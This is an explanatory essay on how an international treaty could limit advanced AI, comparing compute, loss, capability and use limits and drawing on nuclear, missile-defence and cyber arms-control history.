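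Drexler accepts that a state which thinks it is losing might take extreme measures, including nuclear ones, such as a high-altitude explosion that would disable data centres without directly killing people. Removing uncertainty is therefore dangerous too. In the race model, a state with a large lead makes the race safer by revealing it, because the laggard then has little reason to cut corners. But the model leaves out the possibility of attack, and a real laggard might attack before the lead grew any larger.

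## What a treaty could limit, and how it could be checked

States that want to avoid both a careless race and an attack could sign a treaty limiting the compute used to train a model, the abilities the model shows in tests, or the ways people use it. Inspectors can measure compute fairly well, but it only roughly indicates what a model can do. Governments mainly fear dangerous abilities, which inspectors have trouble measuring. Rules on use can be clear, but governments may learn of a violation only after it causes harm.

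### Limits on compute

A compute limit would forbid training runs above a set number of operations, the individual calculations that chips perform. Many current proposals put the line near 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, reports that South Korea's AI law and a Chinese framework both use roughly this figure to identify the most advanced systems, and that a draft American bill aims for a similar threshold. It also describes a proposal by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, for an international reference band from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷. These figures identify models for closer scrutiny, but a treaty could use one of them as a ceiling.

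Inspectors would mostly check chips. Few companies can make the most advanced ones, and all of them depend on machines from one Dutch firm, ASML. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) discusses a ledger that would record where every such chip is. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run of 10²⁶ operations would then need about 29,000 chips for 100 days. A data centre of that size draws tens of megawatts and is hard to hide, although a cheat could use fewer chips for longer or split the work between sites.

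A ceiling of 10²⁶ training operations would have missed many of 2026's strongest models. In December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer operations than that, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that a 10²⁶ threshold had already left one incident, involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face, outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes its training is more efficient, but he can't be sure, since AI companies usually keep these figures secret.

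Better algorithms would also weaken any fixed line over time. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that they make training about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given ability falls quickly:

| Time after signing | Operations needed for the same ability | Chips needed for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| At signing | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
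| One year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,800 |
| Two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 |

Lowering the limit from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would make up for about 15 months of this drift. The parties could keep lowering it, but inspectors would then have to find smaller and smaller groups of chips, and the limit would begin to affect universities and ordinary businesses.

The drift may be slower for a small secret project. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help more in large training runs than in small ones. In his hypothetical example, one technique makes training 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵ operations but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰. If real gains follow this pattern, a cheat with a few hundred chips would gain less efficiency from new methods than the largest companies do.

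Anthropic's disclosure started an argument about whether compute limits can work at all. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called it "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that depend on checking compute. Under one of these, Plan A, researchers would publish their algorithms, on the assumption that inspectors were watching every group of chips large enough to exploit them. Another user, Vladimir_Nesov, replied that Anthropic's statement covered most of its models but perhaps not the strongest. If a leading model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, a rival would still need 10²⁶ to match it. A compute limit can therefore delay a dangerous ability, but the length of the delay depends on how much compute that ability needs, which nobody knows until someone has built it.

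### A measure between compute and ability

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first phase of training. Lower is better. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects improvements in pretraining algorithms.

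In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss figures, but pointed out that loss does not capture what a model learns later through reinforcement learning. On Anthropic's internal ability index, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scores 137 and its o3 scores 149, although GPT-4.5 has the lower loss. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Radar Digital cautions that the index combines results from different test set-ups and that the companies measure loss on different texts, though the latter problem does not affect the comparison between Claude models.

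*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports two further objections from Kaplan. A developer could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable, which would take almost no resources. And companies that could not improve the first phase would work harder on reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Rival states would have stronger reasons than companies to disguise the loss. To catch them, inspectors would need access to the unfinished model, which is among the things a state would least want to show.

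### Limits on tested capabilities

A treaty could instead name the abilities that governments fear. The GCSP article lists four dangers that recur in national policies: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot control. It calls the last the most debated and hardest to define. Chesterman argues that the main gap in global AI governance is the lack of red lines, especially against AI that people could not control or contain.

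The legal scholar Matthijs Maas prefers rules about abilities to bans on techniques. Such rules don't go out of date when algorithms improve. A treaty prohibiting models that can take down a power grid would cover them whether that ability came from more compute, better data or reinforcement learning. But as Chesterman reports, Maas recognises that negotiators who set red lines still have the problem of specifying the harm.

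Suppose a treaty prohibited any model that doubled a beginner's chance of completing the laboratory steps for making a virus. The 2026 trial with 153 beginners could not have shown whether a model violated it, because the results were compatible with anything from hindering beginners to more than doubling their chance of success. The Strategic Foresight Group avoids this difficulty by pairing its compute band with abilities "well beyond the prior state of the art". Comparing two models is easier than measuring danger, but this test identifies new models whether or not they are dangerous, and its standard rises with every release.

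Several governments already want tests before release. An American executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days' access to certain models, and the European Union, China and the United Arab Emirates have rules or company frameworks that also support testing before release. GCSP presents this as the strongest point of agreement among the major powers. But they agree only on the idea of testing, and none of these arrangements requires a government to show its results to a rival.

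Both sides would need to trust any test used to check compliance with a treaty. If the parties published the questions, a developer could train its model to fail them. If one side kept the questions secret, the other would have to trust that side's verdict. Foreign testers would also learn which software flaws the model can exploit. Emery-Xu and colleagues write of cyber weapons that "an enumerated digital arsenal is a compromised arsenal", whereas missiles still work after inspectors have counted them.

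Tests also come after training, so the model already exists by the time they reveal a prohibited ability. Watching its developer delete one copy would not show inspectors that there were no others. If a model fails a test, that is weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

### Limits on uses and outcomes

Negotiators could prohibit particular acts, such as allowing an AI system to launch a nuclear weapon, without restricting AI development. According to Chesterman, a red line around nuclear command and control seems to be gaining support. This rule applies to weak and strong models alike, so states can write it without knowing what next year's models will do. That makes uncertainty about capabilities a much smaller obstacle here than it is to a ceiling on training. States would also give up few civilian benefits.

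Limits on use also let states respond to violations faster than limits on research do. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which prohibits states from placing nuclear weapons in orbit but not from researching how to do so. A state that sees its rival deploy a weapon can respond by deploying its own, rather than having to start a research programme to match one the rival has kept secret.

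The evidence for compliance is often weak, though. A state could disclose its military doctrine without revealing details of its weapons, but a rival would still have to trust that the state's forces followed the doctrine. If software requires an officer's approval before a strike, a programmer might remove the requirement in minutes, and satellite images would not show the change.

Treaties could also deal with outcomes by requiring states to report accidents. California requires AI companies to report critical safety incidents, New York sets a deadline of about 72 hours, and Chinese frameworks call for rapid reports. GCSP suggests 72 hours as an international standard. Prompt reports would help if a model had broken into one bank and others could still protect themselves. If someone had released a pathogen, a report might help doctors respond, but it could not undo the release.

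Any rule enforced only after a violation has a serious problem, because no one knows how large the first violation will be. States usually enforce agreements by threatening to retaliate, but Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that a single violation involving advanced AI could make the violator too powerful to punish. Rules on use also tend to miss what happens inside a company. A rival may most fear a developer using its model to build a stronger one, even though that use involves no attack or accident.

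### The trade-off between transparency and security

Inspections can reveal more than whether a state is keeping an agreement. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) use this to explain why states spend so much on arms when a deal could save them money. They argue that a viable deal needs enough transparency to expose cheating without giving the inspecting side a military advantage. They reject the common explanation that states fear secret cheating, because a state could prove its compliance by allowing inspections.

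In their model, state B may secretly build up its arms while state A watches through its own intelligence services. If the discount on future gains is small enough to ignore, a deal can hold only if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that A detects one that has not yet succeeded. *S* is what the two states together save by avoiding conflict or an arms race. *G* is how much more B would get from succeeding than from being caught, and *k* is the cost of the programme. The left side is what B risks losing by cheating, and the right side is what it hopes to gain.

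Suppose *S* is 30, λ is 0.2 and *k* is 2. To deter B, A must be able to detect at least half of all secret programmes if *G* is 100, and 92% if *G* is 150. If *G* is 170, even certain detection would not deter B. Nobody knows what a secret breakthrough in AI would be worth, so two governments could disagree about whether any amount of checking would be enough, even if they agreed on what inspectors could find.

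If A's intelligence services can't detect enough of what B is doing, B can admit inspectors. But the inspectors might recruit informants or learn how to attack a base, and A might then gain more by breaking the deal than by keeping it. When this danger is severe, no level of inspection satisfies both sides.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three periods that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections even though it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to be sure that Germany stayed inferior. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which states could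 count through espionage. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside. These cases show that a state can refuse inspections without having cheated, but three periods can't show how often the trade-off decides the outcome, and some earlier scholars considered domestic politics the greater obstacle.

The interwar example suggests that states could agree to limit very large data centres more easily than what happens inside them, because buildings and power lines are visible to satellites. To learn a training run's purpose, an inspector would have to examine its code, data and results, and a spy with the same access could copy all three. Satellite monitoring also becomes less useful each year, because efficiency gains mean that a dangerous run would need a smaller building.

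The need to protect companies' secrets also makes verification harder. The United States once rejected a proposed method of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it might expose proprietary information, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). Wasil and colleagues expect states to accept transparency over AI in proportion to the risks they perceive. If they are right, a government that doubts AI's dangers will refuse intrusive inspections even if it is willing to sign a limit.

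Some uncertainty may make states more willing to accept an agreement. In a book on arms control, Vaynman argues that a new leader or social unrest in a rival state can lead to a deal. States that had relied on informal understandings may seek a lightly monitored agreement as a hedge, while states that had expected deception may risk an agreement with intensive verification. These cases concern doubt about a rival's future behavior, so they only indirectly support the idea that doubt about a technology could have the same effect.

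### When civilian and military forms look alike

Inspections are especially difficult when a weapon resembles a civilian product. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) classifies 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can distinguish their military uses from their civilian ones, and by how widely the armed forces and the economy use them. Wide use matters because inspectors of a common technology can learn about many things that the agreement doesn't cover.

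| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Few obstacles (long-range missiles) | Limited inspections can work (warships, aircraft) |
| Hard to distinguish | Needs intrusive inspections, which states can often tolerate (nuclear technology) | States failed to agree in almost every case (drones, cyber weapons, space systems) |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone". Civilian and military activities look alike there, so thorough inspections are necessary, but such inspections would expose too much. Their evidence is qualitative and rests on their own judgements of each technology. They don't claim that technology alone decides whether states cooperate.

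AI models seem to belong in the dead zone. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how a small American drug company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, used AI to search for toxic molecules. The search produced 40,000 candidates within hours, including the nerve agent VX. An inspector watching the company's computers from outside could not have told the search from ordinary drug research. A model also has no distinctive shape, and its owner can switch it from civilian to military work far faster than a shipyard can convert a cargo vessel.

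A ceiling on total compute avoids part of this problem, because inspectors would not have to decide what a training run was for. But it would restrict AI for medicine as much as AI for weapons, so states would give up more benefits in return for easier checks. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly argue that inspectors are more likely to catch a violation in time if the rule bans every run above a fixed size than if it bans only runs for certain purposes.

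Vaynman and Volpe's study of 24 technologies also offers evidence that uncertainty does not explain every failed agreement, because states have struggled to control some weapons whose capabilities they understood well. Even if governments knew exactly what each AI model could do, they might be unable to tell whether a rival was using one to design drugs or poisons.

### Verification, non-proliferation or monopoly

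Emery-Xu and colleagues compare several ways states might control AI, each of which depends differently on knowing what AI can do. Under a non-proliferation regime, a few leading powers would keep the most advanced systems to themselves and agree on norms for their use. They would share some benefits with the excluded countries, perhaps through remote access to models. Of the multilateral options for powerful military technologies, Emery-Xu and colleagues think only this one has a strong historical precedent. Tracking chips across borders is less intrusive than inspecting how a country uses them, and the leading powers would have to give up little.

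The leading powers could still race each other. Non-proliferation would be enough for safety only if the reward for taking risks fell as AI improved, and it is unclear whether that will happen. Efficiency gains would also make a chip embargo less effective, since an excluded state would need fewer chips each year to reach the same capability.

Verified limits on the leading powers themselves would address more of the danger, but Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case in which major powers had restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The record is too short to show that such an agreement is impossible, but it suggests that states would demand strong assurances. They would want to know that they would not end up weaker if the agreement collapsed, and inspectors would have to detect a violation early enough for someone to stop it. In the earlier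 illustration, the 29,000 chips finish their run in 100 days, so inspectors who came twice a year could miss it entirely.

A cap might also keep rivals close together, which would give them strong reasons to cut corners if the cap failed. But Emery-Xu and colleagues think some uncertainty about who is ahead may be necessary to get an agreement started, which is consistent with the veil of uncertainty argument.

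A third possibility is an international monopoly, in which a single body would control the most advanced AI. Inspectors would only have to ensure that nobody else had enough chips to compete, rather than judge what each country's training runs were for. But the number of chips needed to compete would again shrink as algorithms improved. States would also have to trust the body not to abuse its position or fall under one country's control. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that it is too early to say which of these arrangements is most feasible.

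### What current verification proposals can establish

The latest proposals mainly concern companies, but states could adapt them. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes slowing progress by limiting the share of compute a company uses to make its models more capable. The company would log every job on its chips, recording the time used, the model involved and the type of work. Auditors would check the log and publish the totals. In one example, research on capabilities takes 66% of a company's compute without the policy and 20% with it.

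Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating. They argue that further measures could reduce the error to about 6%, even under strong pressure to cheat. But if auditors lost track of 6% of a large company's 500,000 chips, the missing 30,000 could still complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 100 days.

Even a perfect audit of this kind would show how much effort went into making models more capable, not how capable they became. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, then after eight months 20% of the company's compute would achieve what 66% had achieved at the start. The policy would probably slow the growth in efficiency, because finding better algorithms also takes compute, but nobody knows by how much.

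Anthropic has proposed metrics that come closer to measuring ability. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. The share of research done by AI could be a sign that progress was about to speed up, even if the number of chips stayed the same. It would not show whether the next model could design a weapon.

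The company also plans to admit evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation to include embedded evaluators with employee-like access, alongside testing, auditing and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Such evaluators could run their own tests on unreleased models, compare the results with internal records and notice when a developer had not drawn out a model's full ability, none of which can be done by counting chips.

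The American and Chinese governments would be unlikely to give each other's evaluators that access, because anyone able to judge a model so thoroughly could also learn how to build one. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states might accept a neutral third party to monitor private companies. But they doubt that governments will leave the most powerful AI to companies for long, and a military laboratory would be much harder for any outsider to enter.

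## Comparison with nuclear, missile-defence and cyber weapons

Rival states have let inspectors into some of their most dangerous facilities before, and writers on AI most often cite nuclear weapons as a precedent. In 1940, governments did not know what a nuclear bomb would do or roughly how much material it needed, but they knew both by the time they negotiated the main nuclear treaties.

### Before anyone knew whether a bomb would work

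An atomic bomb needs a minimum amount of material, called the critical mass, because in a smaller piece too many neutrons escape before splitting another atom. In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin published an estimate of about 40 metric tons. Early in 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, put it at about a pound. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the range as 44 tons to one pound of uranium-235 and treat it as a sign of how uncertain the technology was. They rely on *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022).

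However, the range mixes figures for two materials. Perrin's figure was for natural uranium oxide, as the physicist Cameron Reed points out in *Francis Perrin's 1939 Analysis of Uranium Criticality*. Frisch and Peierls considered nearly pure uranium-235, the light form that makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. The estimate therefore fell from tons to a pound largely because of a new idea about which material to use. A better training method can similarly overturn estimates for AI.

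*The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* describes the critical size as the only uncertainty in its conclusions. Frisch and Peierls calculated a critical mass of about 600 grams, but they had assumed that neutrons split uranium-235 three times as readily as they do. Critical mass depends on the cube of that quantity, so this mistake alone made their answer 27 times too low. The modern value is about 46 kilograms, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*. Frisch and Peierls also explained that experimenters could settle the question just by separating a small amount of uranium-235 and measuring it, whereas AI developers have no equivalent experiment to run before they train a model.

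In July 1941 the MAUD Committee, which advised the British government on the bomb, estimated that 10 kilograms of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 3,600 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb used five or six times as much uranium-235 and exploded with the force of about 13,000 tons, so Ord considers the estimate good enough for planning. The committee underestimated the cost far more badly, as the American plants for uranium-235 cost more than 40 times what it expected. A British minister in 1941 thus had a better estimate of the bomb's power than of its cost. AI negotiators have nearly the opposite problem, because they can estimate the price of a training run but not the abilities of the resulting model.

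Frisch and Peierls knew even less about their rival. Germany might have been building a bomb in a plant too small to attract attention, so they suggested looking for German purchases of uranium and finding out what a leading Munich chemist was doing. Since production would take months, they wanted Britain to start immediately rather than wait for proof. Germany never came close to a bomb. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act, later said he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail.

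The United States spent about $15 million on the atomic bomb in the first three years of its programme and $1.8 billion in the next three. Emery-Xu and colleagues link the increase to scientists' growing certainty that a bomb was feasible, which suggests that better knowledge can speed up a race. Bad management also explains some of the early delay. According to Ord, the head of the American programme filed the MAUD report away without showing it to his scientists.

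### The control plans of 1944 and 1946

In 1944, before anyone had tested an atomic bomb, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr proposed telling the Soviet Union about the weapon to prevent an arms race. He persuaded Roosevelt, but Churchill refused. Ord observes that the Western allies had little to lose, because Soviet spies were already obtaining the technology.

By 1946 the main uncertainty about the atomic bomb, its destructive power, had been resolved. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima had killed about 140,000 people within five months. In March 1946, an American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority should control uranium and run all dangerous nuclear activities itself. The committee saw no prospect of security in a ban that relied on inspection alone, according to a passage quoted in HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced*.

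The committee left out penalties to avoid suggesting that it mistrusted the Soviet Union. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the United Nations in June, added them. Violators would face "immediate and certain" punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto, according to a history published by the US energy department's scientific information office, OSTI. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a convention prohibiting atomic weapons instead. On 30 December the UN's atomic commission adopted Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Peter Kihss (1946) reported in the *New York Herald Tribune*. The plan also needed Soviet consent in the Security Council and never took effect.

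Stalin started a crash programme to build his own bomb in August 1945. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) blames the failure of the 1944 to 1951 plans for international control on Cold War tension, concern for sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics, as Hatz (2025) reports in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Hatz also describes a study by Boudreaux and colleagues, which concludes that Soviet leaders saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

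Knowing what the atomic bomb did was therefore not enough to produce a treaty. A former adviser to the French delegation recalled in the IAEA Bulletin (1986) that the Soviet Union made a proposal in 1947 very similar to the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, which states did not sign until 1968. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading further. If they are right, perfect tests of AI models would not produce a treaty while one government expected to stay ahead and another expected to catch up.

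The shock of the bomb made leaders more open to ambitious ideas. Zaidi and Dafoe find that for a few years leaders seriously discussed proposals that would normally have seemed naive. An important uncertainty remained in 1946, since nobody knew how soon the Soviet Union would have a bomb. It tested its first in 1949.

### What nuclear inspectors can weigh

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, all but five of the member states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that they keep this promise by accounting for their nuclear material. Its glossary defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which inspectors cannot rule out that a state could make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The figures allow for losses in manufacturing, so they are not critical masses.

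The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb components. It allows 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These times help determine how often inspectors must visit. Nobody could draw up a similar list for AI that shows how much compute would make a catastrophe possible and how long governments would have to prevent it.

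The nuclear figures are partly a political choice. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, as George Moore explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (2025). If the agency adopted the lower number, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money. But states can tolerate a twofold disagreement when the quantity itself does not change, and the agency still uses the uranium figures it published in 1980.

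Those figures still hold, although centrifuges turned out to be about 50 times as efficient as the enrichment methods of the 1940s, according to Ord. A more efficient process makes it easier to produce 25 kilograms of uranium-235 but does not reduce the amount a bomb needs. Compute limits lack this stability because training keeps becoming more efficient.

Nuclear inspectors can measure only the material they find. In the early 1990s, the IAEA discovered that some states had nuclear material at sites they had never declared. A new protocol in 1997 helped the agency check that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. In 2002, according to Wasil and colleagues, an opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme before the agency did.

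Iran has not let inspectors return to the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. In November 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) still did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran had declared at Isfahan, or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency also could not report how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026).

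The agency had earlier put part of that stockpile at 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60%, according to WDEF's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. If all of it were at 60%, it would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. So governments have a good idea of how many bombs the missing material could make, though they don't know where it is or what Iran intends. If inspectors lost track of an AI model, governments might also not know what it could do.

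Inspectors' access also depends on politics, even when weapons are easy to count. Russia halted inspections under New START, its treaty with the United States on long-range nuclear arms, in August 2022. It suspended its participation the next year, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would keep to the treaty's limits, but Wasil and colleagues note that the lack of inspections made this harder to confirm.

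### Missile defence and the Reykjavik summit

Missile defence is a closer precedent for AI's unknown future abilities. In March 1983 President Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). He hoped it would make nuclear missiles useless, perhaps by shooting them down from space, but nobody knew whether this would work. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society concluded that researchers would need at least a decade of intensive work just to judge whether laser and particle-beam weapons could be effective.

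Soviet leaders had reason to fear even a poor shield. A shield that could stop 400 warheads, for example, would make little difference against a Soviet attack with 10,000. But if the United States attacked first and left the Soviet Union with only 500, the shield could stop most of the retaliation. It would also become more useful if both sides reduced their arsenals. The Soviet government therefore refused deep cuts without limits on SDI. It also worried that the United States might put offensive weapons in space.

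Reagan regarded a missile shield as insurance. Even if the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed their missiles, one of them might cheat, or another state might build its own. When he met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in Reykjavik in October 1986, their final proposals were surprisingly close.

| | Soviet proposal | American proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First five years | Halve long-range nuclear arms | Halve long-range nuclear arms |
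| Next five years | Eliminate the rest | Eliminate all offensive ballistic missiles |
| Work on missile defence during the ten years | No testing of space weapons outside laboratories | Research, development and testing allowed by the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty |
| After ten years | Negotiate further | Either side may deploy defences |

The 1986 Reykjavik talks broke down over Gorbachev's demand that the United States confine testing for its Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) to laboratories. Reagan thought that the restriction would end SDI, and Gorbachev would not dismantle his missiles while the United States tested missile defences in space. The two governments also disagreed about which tests the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed. Reagan offered to share the finished technology, but Gorbachev replied that the United States would not even share dairy equipment. Governments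 could similarly disbelieve an offer to share the benefits of future AI systems.

The Americans did not know what SDI would be able to do either, so more candour would not have solved the problem. The two sides still reached an agreement the following year. The physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov argued that SDI would be an expensive "Maginot line in space" that an attacker could easily defeat, and that the Soviet Union should stop making arms cuts conditional on limits to it. In February 1987 Gorbachev separated intermediate-range missiles from the dispute over SDI. That December he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated their ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and each side sent inspectors to verify the other's compliance.

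Uncertainty about SDI held up deep cuts in long-range weapons, the part of the bargain that depended most on SDI. The two countries did not sign a treaty making those cuts until 1991, after the Soviet government had stopped insisting on an agreement about missile defence first. Supporters of SDI argue that fear of the programme brought the Soviet Union to the negotiating table, while others give more weight to its economic troubles and Gorbachev's own aims. If the supporters are right, the same uncertainty both encouraged negotiations and prevented a larger deal.

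The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) is the strongest precedent in arms control against the claim that AI is unique. Its own developers did not know what it would become, its benefits were as speculative as its dangers, and the Soviet Union feared that it might give the United States a lasting advantage. But SDI was a government programme with few civilian uses, and any large test in space would have been visible to the Soviets. The United States also never built the shield Reagan described, whereas AI companies already have working products and release new models every few months.

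### Cyber weapons

Cyber weapons usually depend on secrecy, because a software maker that learns of a flaw can issue a patch for it. The NSA's EternalBlue tool exploited a flaw in Windows. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, and a group called the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May, attackers used it in the WannaCry outbreak, which disrupted British hospitals. Once the flaw and the tool had been disclosed, the tool no longer worked on updated computers, but anyone could use it against computers that had not been updated.

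Counting a state's cyber weapons would reveal little about its strength, because one software flaw may give access to millions of computers and another to only a single old server. Even the owner can't be sure which of its weapons will still work next month, because a routine update may remove a flaw that the software's maker never knew about.

Governments have had more success in agreeing on conduct. In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The agreement did not require either side to reveal its capabilities, but it is unclear how much difference it made. The security company FireEye later reported that the Chinese groups it tracked were breaking into far fewer networks, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing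 China of breaking its promise.

An AI model that can hack raises some of the same problems, but the model keeps its general skill after a demonstration. A state could have the model break into a specially built practice network while foreign observers watched. The observers would learn that the model was skilled without learning about flaws in real systems. However, they could not be sure that the state had brought its best model.

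The five comparison questions show where AI overlaps with these weapons.

| | Nuclear weapons under the treaties | SDI in 1986 | Cyber weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who lacks the knowledge? | Mainly rivals | Everyone | Mainly rivals | Everyone about future models, rivals about secret ones |
| Are benefits as uncertain as harms? | No, nuclear power is familiar | Yes | Less so, since few are civilian | Yes |
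| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, by weighing material and counting missiles | They could count tests but not judge effectiveness | No | They can count chips but not abilities |
| Does research reduce the uncertainty? | Yes, mostly by 1945 | Slowly | Only until the software changes | Partly, but it also creates new systems |
| How fast does it change? | Over decades | Over years | Sometimes within days | Within months |

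AI's future capabilities are unknown, as those of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) were, and its present capabilities are secret, like those of cyber weapons. Unlike either, AI also has civilian benefits, so a government that accepted limits on it might be giving up far more than military strength.

### The debate over the nuclear analogy

Scholars still compare AI mostly with nuclear weapons. Hatz found 43 English-language works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. They cover the early control of new technologies, strategy between rivals, international agreements, and domestic safety rules. Many discuss an "IAEA for AI", but most of these also stress that the model fits poorly. AI software is harder to track than uranium, companies do much of the work, and no disaster comparable to Hiroshima has led governments to agree on the danger.

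Hatz mainly concludes that the nuclear analogy can help even where the technologies differ. Scholars can use it to borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn from failed policies, and discuss radical proposals more easily. The Baruch Plan, for example, is useful mainly as a warning against locking in one country's lead. The review does not show how widely scholars accept the analogy, because it excluded works that discussed it without examining a nuclear case or theory closely enough.

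*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) raises a stronger objection and gives three reasons for it. First, AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas nuclear technology matters politically mainly because of the bomb. Second, AI lacks an ingredient that a few states can withhold from everyone else. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have taken many to China, and other countries may learn to make them. Third, a state either has a nuclear weapon or it doesn't, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

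The second reason is weaker than it looks, because natural uranium was hard to monopolise too. The United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore by the end of the war, but Ord points out that low-grade ore is too abundant for such control to last. Enriched uranium stayed scarce because it took a large industrial effort to produce, as advanced chips do. In one of the works that Hatz reviewed, Sastry and colleagues borrow only the idea of controlling a physical input. They acknowledge that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that nothing in nuclear technology corresponds to releasing a trained model. Baker is more optimistic and argues that AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if states concentrate on chips and prepare the methods early.

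AI's value grows gradually with its capabilities, so no single event corresponds to a first nuclear test, and the danger line is harder to draw. But if a slightly better model brings only a slightly larger advantage, states have less to gain from cheating and less to fear from a small violation. AI Frontiers acknowledges that superintelligence could change this by giving its creator a lasting lead. Some narrower abilities, such as breaking the encryption on a rival's messages, may also be closer to all-or-nothing.

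AI Frontiers recommends building instead on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common standards for a widely used technology. Such standards could make AI safer in aircraft or hospitals, where regulators can see how people use it, but they would do less to reassure a government about a rival's secret model. Nuclear safeguards were designed for that kind of mistrust, but they rely on a fixed quantity of material, and nobody has found an equivalent for AI.

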